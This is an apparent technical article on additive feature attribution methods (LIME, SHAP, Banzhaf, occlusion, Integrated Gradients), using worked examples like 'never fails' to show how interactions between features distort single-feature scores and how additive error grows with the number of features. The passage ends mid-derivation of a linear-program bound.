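# Additive feature attribution: how accurate single-feature scores are as the number of features grows

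## What does it mean to give each input feature its own score?

Additive feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output on a single input by giving each feature of that input a score. A feature is any unit that receives a score, such as a table column, a word, a sentence or an image patch. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it, and the scores of several features are supposed to add up to their combined effect. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that diagnoses flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can check this short list against her own knowledge.

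A model with $d$ features can respond differently to each of the $2^d$ combinations of present and missing features, and $d$ scores cannot represent all of those responses. How much information the scores leave out depends on how the model combines its features and on what counts as "missing".

### Removing features

Most attribution methods measure a feature's contribution by running the model without it. Few models accept an input with a missing feature, so removing, or masking, a feature means replacing it with a reference value, a mask token or values drawn from data. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ the subset that is kept. Then $f(S)$ is the model's output when all features outside $S$ are removed, $f(D)$ is its output for the original input, and $f(\varnothing)$ is its output when every feature is removed.

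*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found that 26 explanation methods use this operation. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they track and how they condense the results into scores. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) lists three popular ways to remove features. Here $F$ is the model itself, $x$ is the input and $\bar S$ is the set of removed features.

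- Baseline removal inserts fixed reference values $r$, such as zeros or grey pixels: $f(S) = F(x_S, r_{\bar S})$.
- Marginal removal draws the missing values from a dataset without regard to the kept ones and averages the outputs: $f(S) = \mathbb{E}[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
- Conditional removal averages only over values that go with the kept ones: $f(S) = \mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

If a patient record keeps "pregnant" but "sex" is removed, marginal removal will fill in "male" about half the time, while conditional removal almost never will. The two methods therefore produce different functions $f(S)$ from the same model, and different scores. Some popular operations do not strictly remove a feature. Covert and colleagues require that $f(S)$ not depend on the removed values, and blurring part of an image fails this test because a large object such as a mountain can still be visible after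 blurring.

The output also has to be a single number. For a classifier, it can be the probability of one class or the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Choosing the number takes more care when the model generates text. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, track how probable the model's original answer remains after they mask parts of the prompt. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst names the output to explain, the parts held fixed and the features that may receive a score. When a small language model's own earlier words could receive a score, they received 29 percent of the total attribution across 120 questions, while the question received only 25 percent. To learn which part of the question mattered, an analyst would have to hold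 those earlier words fixed and score only the prompt.

### The additive form

Once $f(S)$ is settled, an additive explanation is a second, much simpler function that tries to match it:

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

The constant $\phi_0$ is the explanation's value with every feature removed, and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this class of methods and showed that six existing ones belonged to it. In these explanations, each feature must add the same amount regardless of which other features are present. The methods below all return scores of this kind but choose them differently.

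The simplest score, called **leave-one-out** or **occlusion**, is the change in output when one feature is removed from the full input, $\phi_i = f(D) - f(D \setminus \{i\})$. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across an image and watched the classifier's output to learn whether the network had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the same idea to words and phrases, and also looked for words whose removal improved the model's decision. Leave-one-out takes little compute, with one model evaluation per feature plus one for the full input. The scores also depend on the size of the unit removed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017),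 occluded the same picture with patches of different sizes, and the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. If the effects were additive, a large patch's score would equal the sum of the scores of the small patches that make it up.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. LIME removes random sets of features, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the original. To keep the explanation readable, it uses only a handful of features, which it selects before fitting the final weights. The main limitation, which they acknowledged, is that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the original input. They suggested measuring the fit on the sampled inputs and showing that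 figure to the user.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

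$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

Shapley values add up to exactly $f(D) - f(\varnothing)$, so adding them to $f(\varnothing)$ gives the model's output on the original input. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property, give absent features a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every context. The proof does not establish that sums of these scores predict $f(S)$ well for any $S$ smaller than the full input.

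A close relative, the Banzhaf value, comes from a 1964 measure of power in voting. It averages the same changes but gives every subset of the other features equal weight:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

The Shapley formula gives every subset *size* the same total weight, so a nearly empty or nearly full subset gets far more weight than a medium-sized one. Banzhaf values do not in general add up to $f(D) - f(\varnothing)$.

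**Gradient times input** is a shortcut for scoring features in neural networks. It multiplies a feature's value by the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the feature changes slightly. The score, $\phi_i = x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$, is a first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if the feature went to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this score and shows where it fails. In the paper's experiment, a network learned to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. Gradient times input missed the GATA pattern. The paper's own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, found both. Gradient times input can miss a feature that matters because the gradient can be zero at the input even if the output changes as the feature goes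 from zero to its current value.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed that problem by averaging the gradient along the straight path from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the variable a score of 0. Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 1, the full change in output from the baseline $x = 0$. Integrated Gradients scores always sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Computing them takes about 20 to 300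 calls to the network, regardless of the number of features.

These methods are all about a decade old, and people still use them. Kang and colleagues listed LIME, SHAP and the Banzhaf value as the popular choices in 2025. *midr* (2025), a paper on another way of decomposing black-box models, calls the Python library *shap* the most widely recognised implementation of SHAP. In *PolySHAP* (2026), Fumagalli, Witter and Musco describe KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses a sample of altered inputs, as one of the most widely used methods that treat the model as a black box. Nguyen (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on two language models, one of which starts from masked text and fills it in instead of writing from left to right. For models of that kind, Nguyen also proposes disturbing each stage of generation and scoring it by the change in the output, which is occlusion applied to steps instead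 of words.

### A two-word example: "never fails"

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as their running example. Here, "never" and "fails" are the only two features, and the other four words stay in place. The second column below shows invented outputs for a sentiment model, chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Positive numbers mean praise.

| Words kept | Output $f(S)$ | Best additive fit $g(S)$ | Error $f(S) - g(S)$ |
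| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| "never" | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| "fails" | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| both | +1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

Each word alone lowers the output by 1. If the effects added up, the two words together would give −2, but the model returns +1. The gap of 3 is the interaction, which is the part of a set's joint effect not accounted for by the effects of its smaller subsets. An interaction's order is the number of features in the set, so this one has order two.

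Now look for the straight-line sum that comes closest to all four outputs, counting each equally. With "never" present the average output is 0, and with "never" absent it is −0.5, so the word's slope is 0.5. The same holds for "fails". The overall average is −0.25, which puts the intercept at −0.75. To judge the fit, Kang and colleagues use a standard measure, faithfulness or $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(f(S) - g(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

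Here $\bar f$ is the average output over all masked inputs. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it is worse. In the example, the squared errors add up to 2.25 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 2.75, so $R^2 = 1 - 2.25/2.75 \approx 0.18$.

Even the best possible sum leaves 82 percent of the variation unexplained. Because the fit used every possible masked input, all of this is additive error, the error that remains when the scores are exact. The scores are also misleading. They give each word half a point of positive sentiment, although either word on its own makes the review sound more negative. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern for their sentence, where single-feature methods assigned positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails".

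### Two ways to write the missing part

Adding terms for sets of features repairs the sum completely, and there are two common ways to do it. One uses terms that count only when every feature of a set is present:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T), \qquad a(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |R|} f(R)$$

The weight $a(T)$ is the AND coefficient of the set $T$, also called the Möbius coefficient or the Harsanyi dividend. The alternating signs subtract what smaller sets already account for. In the example, the pair has the coefficient $a = 1 - (-1) - (-1) + 0 = 3$, each single word has the coefficient −1, and the constant is 0.

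The other way uses terms that are always switched on and only change sign, depending on whether an even or an odd number of the set's features is masked:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq D} p(T)\,(-1)^{|T \setminus S|}, \qquad p(T) = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_{S \subseteq D} f(S)\,(-1)^{|T \setminus S|}$$

These weights are called parity coefficients, or Fourier coefficients. In the example, the constant is −0.25, and the coefficients are 0.25 for each single word and 0.75 for the pair. Parity terms are uncorrelated when all masked inputs count equally, so each term contributes its squared coefficient to the total variation. The two single words contribute $0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125$ out of a total of $0.6875$, which is again 0.18. This calculation always gives the best additive $R^2$.

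Pair terms in the AND and parity systems differ by more than scale. An output that is 1 when three particular features are all present and 0 otherwise has a single term in AND form, of order three. In parity form it has eight terms of size 1/8, three of which belong to pairs. Conversely, a pure three-way parity term of size 1 becomes an AND term of 8 for the triple, −4 for each pair, 2 for each single feature and a constant of −1. The highest order present, and whether there is any interaction at all, are the same in both systems. But a statement such as "most of the effect sits in single features and pairs" has no definite meaning unless its author names the system. Kang and colleagues chose the parity form partly because AND terms overlap, which amplifies noise in the measured outputs, and they report that an earlier algorithm built on AND terms failed in practice for that reason.

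### Which masked inputs count

The figure of 0.18 rests on a decision to weigh the four inputs equally. Other decisions are possible, and Covert and colleagues worked out how much follows from them. Suppose one chooses the constant and the scores to minimise a weighted error:

$$\sum_{S \subseteq D} w(S)\, \big(f(S) - g(S)\big)^2$$

The best scores are the Banzhaf values when all subsets have equal weight, and the leave-one-out scores when only the full input and the inputs that lack one feature have weight. Shapley values come from a weighting that favours nearly empty and nearly full inputs and requires an exact match on the empty and full inputs. LIME uses weights that fall with distance from the original input. Much of the difference between these methods' scores therefore comes from which altered inputs the scores are fitted to match most closely.

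The example shows how much the result can depend on the way accuracy is measured. A leave-one-out fit reproduces three of the four outputs exactly and misses the fourth, the one with neither word, by 3. The Shapley explanation has a constant of 0 and a score of 0.5 per word. It is exact for the full phrase and the empty one, so it has perfect local accuracy, but it predicts +0.5 for each word alone, where the model returns −1. Its $R^2$ over all four inputs, weighted equally, is −0.64, which is worse than always guessing the average output.

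None of these fits is wrong, so an accuracy figure needs to come with a description of the masked inputs used to compute it. Kang and colleagues, for instance, test each explanation on 10,000 random masks per input. When there are many features, nearly all subsets keep roughly half of them, so an $R^2$ that weights all masks equally mostly measures accuracy on heavily masked inputs. It may be a poor guide to what happens when a user deletes one word.

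### Three sources of error

Additive error is only one reason that scores can be misleading. It comes from the form of the explanation, so unlimited computing power would not remove it.

Estimation error comes from running the model on too few inputs to compute the scores exactly. Without shortcuts that exploit a model's structure, exact Shapley or Banzhaf values require the output for every subset of features, which means about a million model evaluations for 20 features and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Practical methods instead run the model on $m$ altered inputs, with $m$ far below $2^d$, and return scores that differ from the exact ones. The error can be large even in the two-word example. An equal-weight fit that sampled only three inputs and missed the one with both words would score each word at −1 instead of 0.5. It would still have a perfect $R^2$ on its own sample because it would match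 all three outputs. More evaluations reduce estimation error but do not change the additive error.

The altered inputs can also be a source of error. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that an image with scrambled pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and that the output may fall for that reason alone. They could not devise an empirical test that distinguished artefacts of the alteration from faults in the model or the attribution method. In the example, the output for "neither word" is the model's output for "Her acting [MASK] [MASK] to impress", a string no reviewer wrote. If the model returned −2 for that string instead of 0, the AND coefficient of the pair would drop from 3 to 1, even though the model still treated the real sentence the same way. The $R^2$ of the additive fit would also rise from 0.18 to about 0.95.

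## Where does a joint effect go when only single-feature scores are reported?

The two words in "never fails" have an interaction of 3, but an additive explanation has no term for it. Instead, each attribution method adds some fraction of the interaction to each word's score. For methods that remove features, that fraction depends only on the method and on how many features interact. Two methods can therefore give the same word scores with opposite signs, even when both compute their scores exactly.

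### Four allocation rules

The fractions follow from the AND coefficients. The output $f(S)$ is the sum of $a(T)$ over every set $T$ that lies inside $S$. When feature $i$ joins $S$, it switches on the terms that contain $i$ and whose other members are already there. It changes nothing else. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this step, which in the notation used here is

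$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S \cup \{i\},\; i \in T} a(T)$$

Removal-based scores are averages of this difference over some choice of $S$. The weight of $a(T)$ in the average is the probability that all the other members of $T$ are already present when $i$ is added. This probability is easy to compute for four common scores.

- Insertion adds the feature to an empty input and records the change, $f(\{i\}) - f(\varnothing)$. Enouen and Liu call it "leave-one-in". No other feature is present, so the probability is 0 for every set larger than $\{i\}$, and the score is $a(\{i\})$.
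- For leave-one-out, all other features are present, so the probability is 1, and the score is the sum of $a(T)$ over all sets containing $i$.
- For the Shapley value, the features arrive in random order. Feature $i$ completes the set $T$ only if it arrives last among the members of $T$, which happens with probability $1/|T|$.
- For the Banzhaf value, each other feature is present with probability 1/2. All $|T| - 1$ of them are present with probability $1/2^{|T|-1}$.

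"Never fails" has AND coefficients of −1 for each word and 3 for the pair, which gives these scores:

| Method | Fraction of $a(T)$ that each member receives | Score of each word | Sum of both scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | none, if $T$ has two or more members | −1 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out | all of it | −1 + 3 = +2 | +4 |
| Shapley | $1/\lvert T \rvert$ | −1 + 3/2 = +0.5 | +1 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{\lvert T \rvert - 1}$ | −1 + 3/2 = +0.5 | +1 |

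Adding both words raises the output by 1, and only the Shapley and Banzhaf scores sum to 1. The Banzhaf scores do so only because there are two features. The leave-one-out scores sum to 4 because they count the interaction once for each word. The Shapley score of 0.5 for "never" is the average of its effect when it is added first (−1) and when it is added second (+2), and no single insertion or deletion of the word changes the output by 0.5.

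These rules belong to a larger family of scores that average a feature's marginal effects. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) points out that any such score, whatever its weights, is a weighted sum of AND coefficients. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) builds a general framework for attribution on such sums. If a model has no interactions, every score in the family whose weights add up to 1 equals $a(\{i\})$, so disagreement between exact scores of this kind is evidence of interactions. Insertion and leave-one-out are the pair that takes the fewest model evaluations to compare, about $2d$. The gap between them is the sum of all interactions that involve the feature, which is 3 for "never". A gap of zero does not rule out interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel.

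### When every feature is needed, and when any one is enough

Two simple functions show how far the rules can diverge. The AND of $d$ features returns 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero coefficient is $a(D) = 1$. The OR of $d$ features returns 1 if at least one is present. It has a coefficient for every non-empty set: +1 for single features, −1 for pairs, +1 for triples, and so on with alternating signs. With two or more features, the scores are:

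| Method | Each feature's score for AND | Each feature's score for OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | $1/d$ | $1/d$ |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{d-1}$ | $1/2^{d-1}$ |

Leave-one-out misses redundant features because it gives both inputs to OR a score of 0. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the model to call it positive. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so both score 0, although deleting them together would change the verdict. The pair's coefficient of −1 cancels each word's own +1. Long inputs tend to be repetitive, so this problem is likely to grow with the number of features. It may also explain why Ancona and colleagues saw occlusion scores concentrate on the main subject of a picture only when they removed large patches, since removing a small patch of an animal's fur leaves plenty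 of other fur in view.

Unlike deletion, insertion detects every feature of an OR and none of an AND, because adding one feature of an AND to an empty input doesn't change the output. Both methods miss every feature of some functions, such as one that returns 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Adding one feature to an empty input leaves the output at 0, and removing one from the full input leaves it at 1, so every feature scores 0 under both methods. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2.

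Shapley and Banzhaf values avoid these zeros, but they cannot distinguish AND from OR. A user who sees ten Shapley scores of 0.1 cannot tell whether deleting one feature would destroy the prediction or make no difference. The scores would also be 0.1 if the model needed any three of the ten features, or any seven, because the features are interchangeable and the scores must add up to 1. Enouen and Liu make the same point about synergy, where features achieve something only together, and redundancy, where they carry the same information. Shapley values divide both kinds of interaction equally among the features involved, so the scores do not show which kind is present.

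Conditional removal fills in missing features with values that fit the kept ones, so redundancy can come from the data alone. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of it. Keeping either feature determines the value of both, so $f(S)$ behaves like an OR, and $x_2$ receives half of the credit although the model never uses it.

The scores in the table also shrink as $d$ grows. Each Shapley score is 0.1 in a ten-feature AND and 0.01 in a hundred-feature AND. The scores shrink because more features share the interaction, so a longer input lowers them only if it brings larger interactions. If two words interact and the other 98 do nothing, each of the two still receives half the effect. Cutting the same input into smaller pieces can also lower the scores, because an effect that belonged to two phrases may then be divided among eight words. Banzhaf scores shrink much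 faster. In a ten-feature AND, each feature receives 1/512, and all ten scores together account for only 2 percent of the change in output.

### What Shapley values cannot register

A result from 2026 describes exactly which part of a model's behaviour Shapley values leave out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, compare each set $S$ with its complement $S^c$, the set of all features outside $S$. They split the function into two parts:

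$$f_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{f(S) - f(S^c)}{2}, \qquad f_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{f(S) + f(S^c)}{2}$$

Swapping the kept and removed features changes the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. By the theorem, the Shapley values of $f$ equal those of $f_{\text{odd}}$, so the even part does not affect them.

The proof is short. In the Shapley formula, the output for a set $S$ that contains $i$ has the weight $w_{|S|-1}$, where $w_k = \frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{k}^{-1}$. The output for the complement, which lacks $i$, has the weight $-w_{d-|S|}$. Binomial coefficients are symmetric, so these weights have the same size and opposite signs, and the formula becomes

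$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} w_{|S|-1}\, \big[ f(S) - f(S^c) \big]$$

The weights in this sum add up to 1, so a Shapley value is a weighted average of differences. Each difference is the output of $f$ for a set that includes the feature minus its output for the features outside that set. Any part of the output that is the same for both cancels.

If a set has an even number of members, swapping the kept and removed features does not change whether the number of masked members is even or odd, so the set's parity term keeps its sign. Parity terms of even order are therefore even functions and contribute nothing to any Shapley value. A parity term of odd order contributes $2p(T)/|T|$ to each member of its set $T$. Several earlier papers, including the one by Kang and colleagues, found that only the odd orders enter this formula. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a separate proof and used the result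 to design a more accurate estimator.

The smallest example is the parity of two features. The model returns +1 when both features or neither are present, and −1 when exactly one is. Its AND coefficients are 1 for the constant, −2 for each feature and 4 for the pair, so each Shapley value is $-2 + 4/2 = 0$. Yet when both features are present, removing either takes the output from +1 to −1, the largest change possible for this model. Leave-one-out gives each feature +2 and insertion gives each −2, so these cruder scores do show that the features affect the output.

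"Never fails" is a less artificial case in which single-feature scores omit most of the variation in output. Its parity coefficients are 0.25 for each word and 0.75 for the pair. Each word's Shapley score of 0.5 comes entirely from its own coefficient. The pair's coefficient accounts for 82 percent of the variation, but changing it alone would not change the scores. For example, a second model could return 0 for neither word, +2 for either word alone and +1 for both. Each word alone is strong praise in this model but criticism in the original. Both models have the same Shapley explanation, with a constant of 0 and a score of 0.5 per word.

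The theorem gives a second reason why the entries for AND and OR match in the table. Both functions have the same odd part, which is +1/2 for the full input, −1/2 for the empty input and 0 everywhere else, so they differ only in their even parts.

Shapley values do reflect pairwise interactions in general, since each member of a pair $T$ still receives half of $a(T)$. Written in parity form, the AND of two features consists of a constant, two single-feature terms and a pair term, all of size 1/4. The single-feature terms produce the two shares of 1/2, and the pair term contributes nothing to the Shapley values. Parity interactions of odd order do affect these values, but their contributions look like the separate effects of single features. For example, a pure three-way parity term of size 1 gives each of its members a Shapley score of 2/3. Banzhaf values omit even these interactions, because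 the Banzhaf value of a feature is exactly twice its own parity coefficient and includes nothing from any larger set.

### Methods that use gradients

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depend on the model's slopes, so the outputs on masked inputs alone do not determine their scores. For example, at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ has the same masked outputs as an AND of two features, because setting either variable to zero makes the output zero.

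| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley with baseline removal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Integrated Gradients averages each variable's slope along the straight path from the baseline, where both variables equal $\alpha$ at each point. The slopes are $2\alpha^2$ for $x_1$ and $\alpha^2$ for $x_2$, so the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. Gradient times input uses only the slopes at the end of the path, which are 2 and 1, so its scores add up to three times the actual output. If the function were $x_1 x_2$, all four masked outputs would be the same, and so the leave-one-out and Shapley scores would not change, but the Integrated Gradients scores would become 1/2 each.

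Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both distribute the full change of 1, so adding up the scores cannot show which division is right. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the change from the baseline, a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero, and the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. If a function depends on only one feature, the first two conditions give that feature the whole change. With the third condition, all such methods agree on every additive model and can differ only in how they divide interactions.

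Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that every such method equals a gradient-times-input score plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. The remainder is zero for a model with no curvature. For other models, their upper bound on the remainder grows in proportion to the number of features if the other quantities in the bound stay fixed. The bound therefore allows larger disagreements between methods on long inputs, but does not prove that they occur.

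### Classifying methods by their allocation rules

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes gradient-based and removal-based methods in one system. It writes the model as a Taylor expansion, a sum of powers and products of the features' distances from the baseline, and groups the terms by the features that occur in them. The terms that involve exactly the features in $T$ add up to the AND coefficient $a(T)$ for baseline removal. Each method is a rule for assigning the terms to features. The Shapley value splits a term equally among its features, Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, and leave-one-out gives the whole term to every feature involved. For $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$, Integrated Gradients assigns shares of 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, while the Shapley value assigns 1/3 to each.

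In their example, a scene classifier's score for "study room" is 3 if a book is present, plus 2 more if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present. When all three are present, the output is 5. The book's Shapley value is $3 + 2/3$, while its leave-one-out score is 5. The desk and the lamp each have a leave-one-out score of 2, so the three leave-one-out scores add up to 9.

Deng and colleagues judge the fourteen methods by three criteria. A method should cover nearly all of the expansion, give no part of a term to features absent from it, and distribute each term exactly once. Six methods pass all three, among them the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and two versions of DeepLIFT. Leave-one-out fails the third criterion because it counts an interaction among $k$ features $k$ times. Occluding whole image patches also fails the second, since each pixel in a patch is credited with interactions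 that involve only its neighbours. Gradient times input fails the first because, according to the paper, it keeps only a first-order term. That description fits an expansion around the input itself. Around a baseline of zero, gradient times input multiplies each term by the feature's exponent in that term, which is why it produced 2 and 1 for $x_1^2 x_2$.

To check the algebra, they compared the scores their formulas predict with those that seven of the methods return on models trained to recognise handwritten digits. For a small neural network, the average discrepancy was at most 2.7 percent. The test used only first- and second-order terms, and its baseline was the original image with random noise added, so it gives little evidence of how well two orders would suffice with a distant baseline such as a black image.

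The criteria test how a method allocates effects, and a method that fails one can still be the right tool. Leave-one-out counts interactions more than once, but it exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, which Shapley values generally do not. Deng and colleagues caution that passing all three criteria does not make a method ideal, and they suggest that the choice between passing methods should depend on the task. In images, for example, Integrated Gradients tends to give bright pixels a larger share of each interaction, and an equal split may be more suitable.

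### An early warning

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 0.96 probability of survival. SHAP assigned +0.41 to his age, +0.24 to his class and −0.09 to his sex. LIME assigned −0.16 to his age, −0.03 to his class and +0.41 to his sex, so all three effects had opposite signs under the two methods.

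Interactions are not the only possible cause of that conflict, since LIME and SHAP also test different altered inputs. A second comparison in the paper keeps the model, passenger and method the same and changes only the order of the features. It uses Break Down, a method that adds the features one at a time in a chosen order and reports each change. With the order sex, class, age, travelling in second class lowered the boy's chances by 7 percentage points, and his age then raised them by 81. With the order sex, age, class, his age raised them by 27 points, and second class then raised them by 48. Second class helped this passenger because he was a child. Once sex is included, class alone contributes −7 points, age alone +27 and the two together +75, which leaves an interaction of about 55 points.

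Gosiewska and Biecek proposed two remedies. The first is to compute the contributions for many random orders and show their spread next to the average. For an additive function the spread is zero, while for "never" the contributions would range from −1 to +2. The second is a method called iBreakDown, which looks for pairs of features with large interactions and reports each such pair as one item. For the boy, it showed a joint contribution of 53.5 points for age and class.

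Gosiewska and Biecek also tried to measure how common interactions are. They ran iBreakDown on 50 predictions from each of four models on 28 datasets, 5,600 explanations in all, and reported that about 71 percent contained interactions. However, their published counts for each dataset add up to only 2,036 explanations, or 36 percent. The share was 51 percent for random forests and 15 percent for models built from single-split trees, even though the latter have no interactions by design. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the detections in single-split models to correlations in the data. The output scale is another possible cause, because these models usually add up their effects as logits, and converting a sum of logits into a probability creates interactions. The benchmark supports the claim that interactions are common in models of tabular data, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that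 most explanations contain them.

Tan, Hooker and colleagues, in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, take a similar view of explanations that summarise a whole model. When a model is not additive, no unique additive explanation describes it perfectly, and the methods they compared distributed the interactions differently. They cite simulations of genetic data in which importance measures, including SHAP, identified the genes with the largest separate effects but differed in how they treated the genes that acted through interactions.

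### Credit or prediction?

One reply to these criticisms is that Shapley values were designed to divide a total, not to predict the effect of removing one feature. Shapley's original problem was to divide a team's earnings. If three partners earn money only when all three work, paying each a third is reasonable, even though the firm would lose all its income if one left. On this view, a SHAP explanation divides credit for the total change $f(D) - f(\varnothing)$ among the features. The equal shares for AND and OR are then correct, because the features play identical roles. The zeros for the parity of two features are also correct, because the output is +1 both with the two features and with neither, so there is no change to divide. Enouen and Liu make a related argument when they object to tests that treat SHAP scores as a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes in a feature.

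The defence correctly explains why a score of 0.1 can be a fair share even though deleting the feature would remove the whole effect. It does not show that the equal split is the only fair one, since Integrated Gradients also allocates the full change but divides $x_1^2 x_2$ differently. Under this defence, the scores also no longer serve as predictions about altered inputs, which a user needs to decide which word to delete or to tell whether two words depend on each other.

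Additive scores can still be useful to readers even though they don't show interactions separately. Tan and colleagues found that explanations with explicit interactions tended to be more accurate than additive ones, but that the machine-learning practitioners in their user study made better use of the additive ones. The participants worked with explanations of whole models, so the result may not apply to scores for a single prediction.

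## How does the error of the best additive fit change as features are added?

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the error of even the best possible single-feature scores can grow exponentially with the number of features, $d$, and gives two very simple functions as examples. This error is a total over all $2^d$ subsets of the features, and it grows only because the number of subsets does. For both functions, the average error per subset shrinks as features are added, even though there are more sets of features that can interact.

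### The Sum-of-Parts bounds

You and colleagues study self-attributing neural networks, which compute a prediction as a sum of contributions, so that the explanation is part of the model. In a per-feature network, each contribution belongs to a single feature. To test the contributions, they set features to zero and compare the change in the true function with the sum of the scores. There are two versions of the test:

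$$\text{Ins}(S) = \Big| f(S) - f(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big|, \qquad \text{Del}(S) = \Big| f(D) - f(D \setminus S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big|$$

Insertion error is the error for adding the set $S$ to an empty input, and deletion error is the error for removing $S$ from the full input. The total error is the sum over all $2^d$ choices of $S$.

The first test function is the product of all $d$ features. When the features are binary (0 or 1), this is the AND function. The second splits the features into three blocks of equal size and adds the product of the features in blocks 1 and 2 to the product of those in blocks 2 and 3. With binary features, its output is 2 if every feature is 1, 1 if only block 1 or only block 3 contains a 0, and 0 otherwise.

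You et al. say that these functions have "highly correlated features", which is confusing because their theorems involve no data distribution, so nothing in them is correlated in the statistical sense. They mean that the function multiplies features together. A product of features has the error they describe even when the features are statistically independent, and an additive function has no such error even when its features are strongly correlated.

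**The linear program.** Finding the scores with the lowest total error is a linear program. Let $c$ list the true changes, one for each subset, and let $M$ be a table with a row for each subset and a 1 in the columns of its members. The program is

$$\min_{\phi,\,\beta} \; \sum_S \beta_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \ge c - M\phi, \quad \beta \ge M\phi - c$$

The two constraints force each $\beta_S$ to be at least as large as the absolute error on $S$, and minimising the sum makes them equal. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions bound the first. In this case the dual looks for a weight $y_S$ between −1 and 1 for each subset:

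$$\max_y \; \sum_S y_S\, c_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad -1 \le y_S \le 1, \quad M^\top y = 0$$

The last condition says that, for every feature, the weights of the subsets containing it cancel out. The scores then drop out of the weighted sum, and for any scores at all

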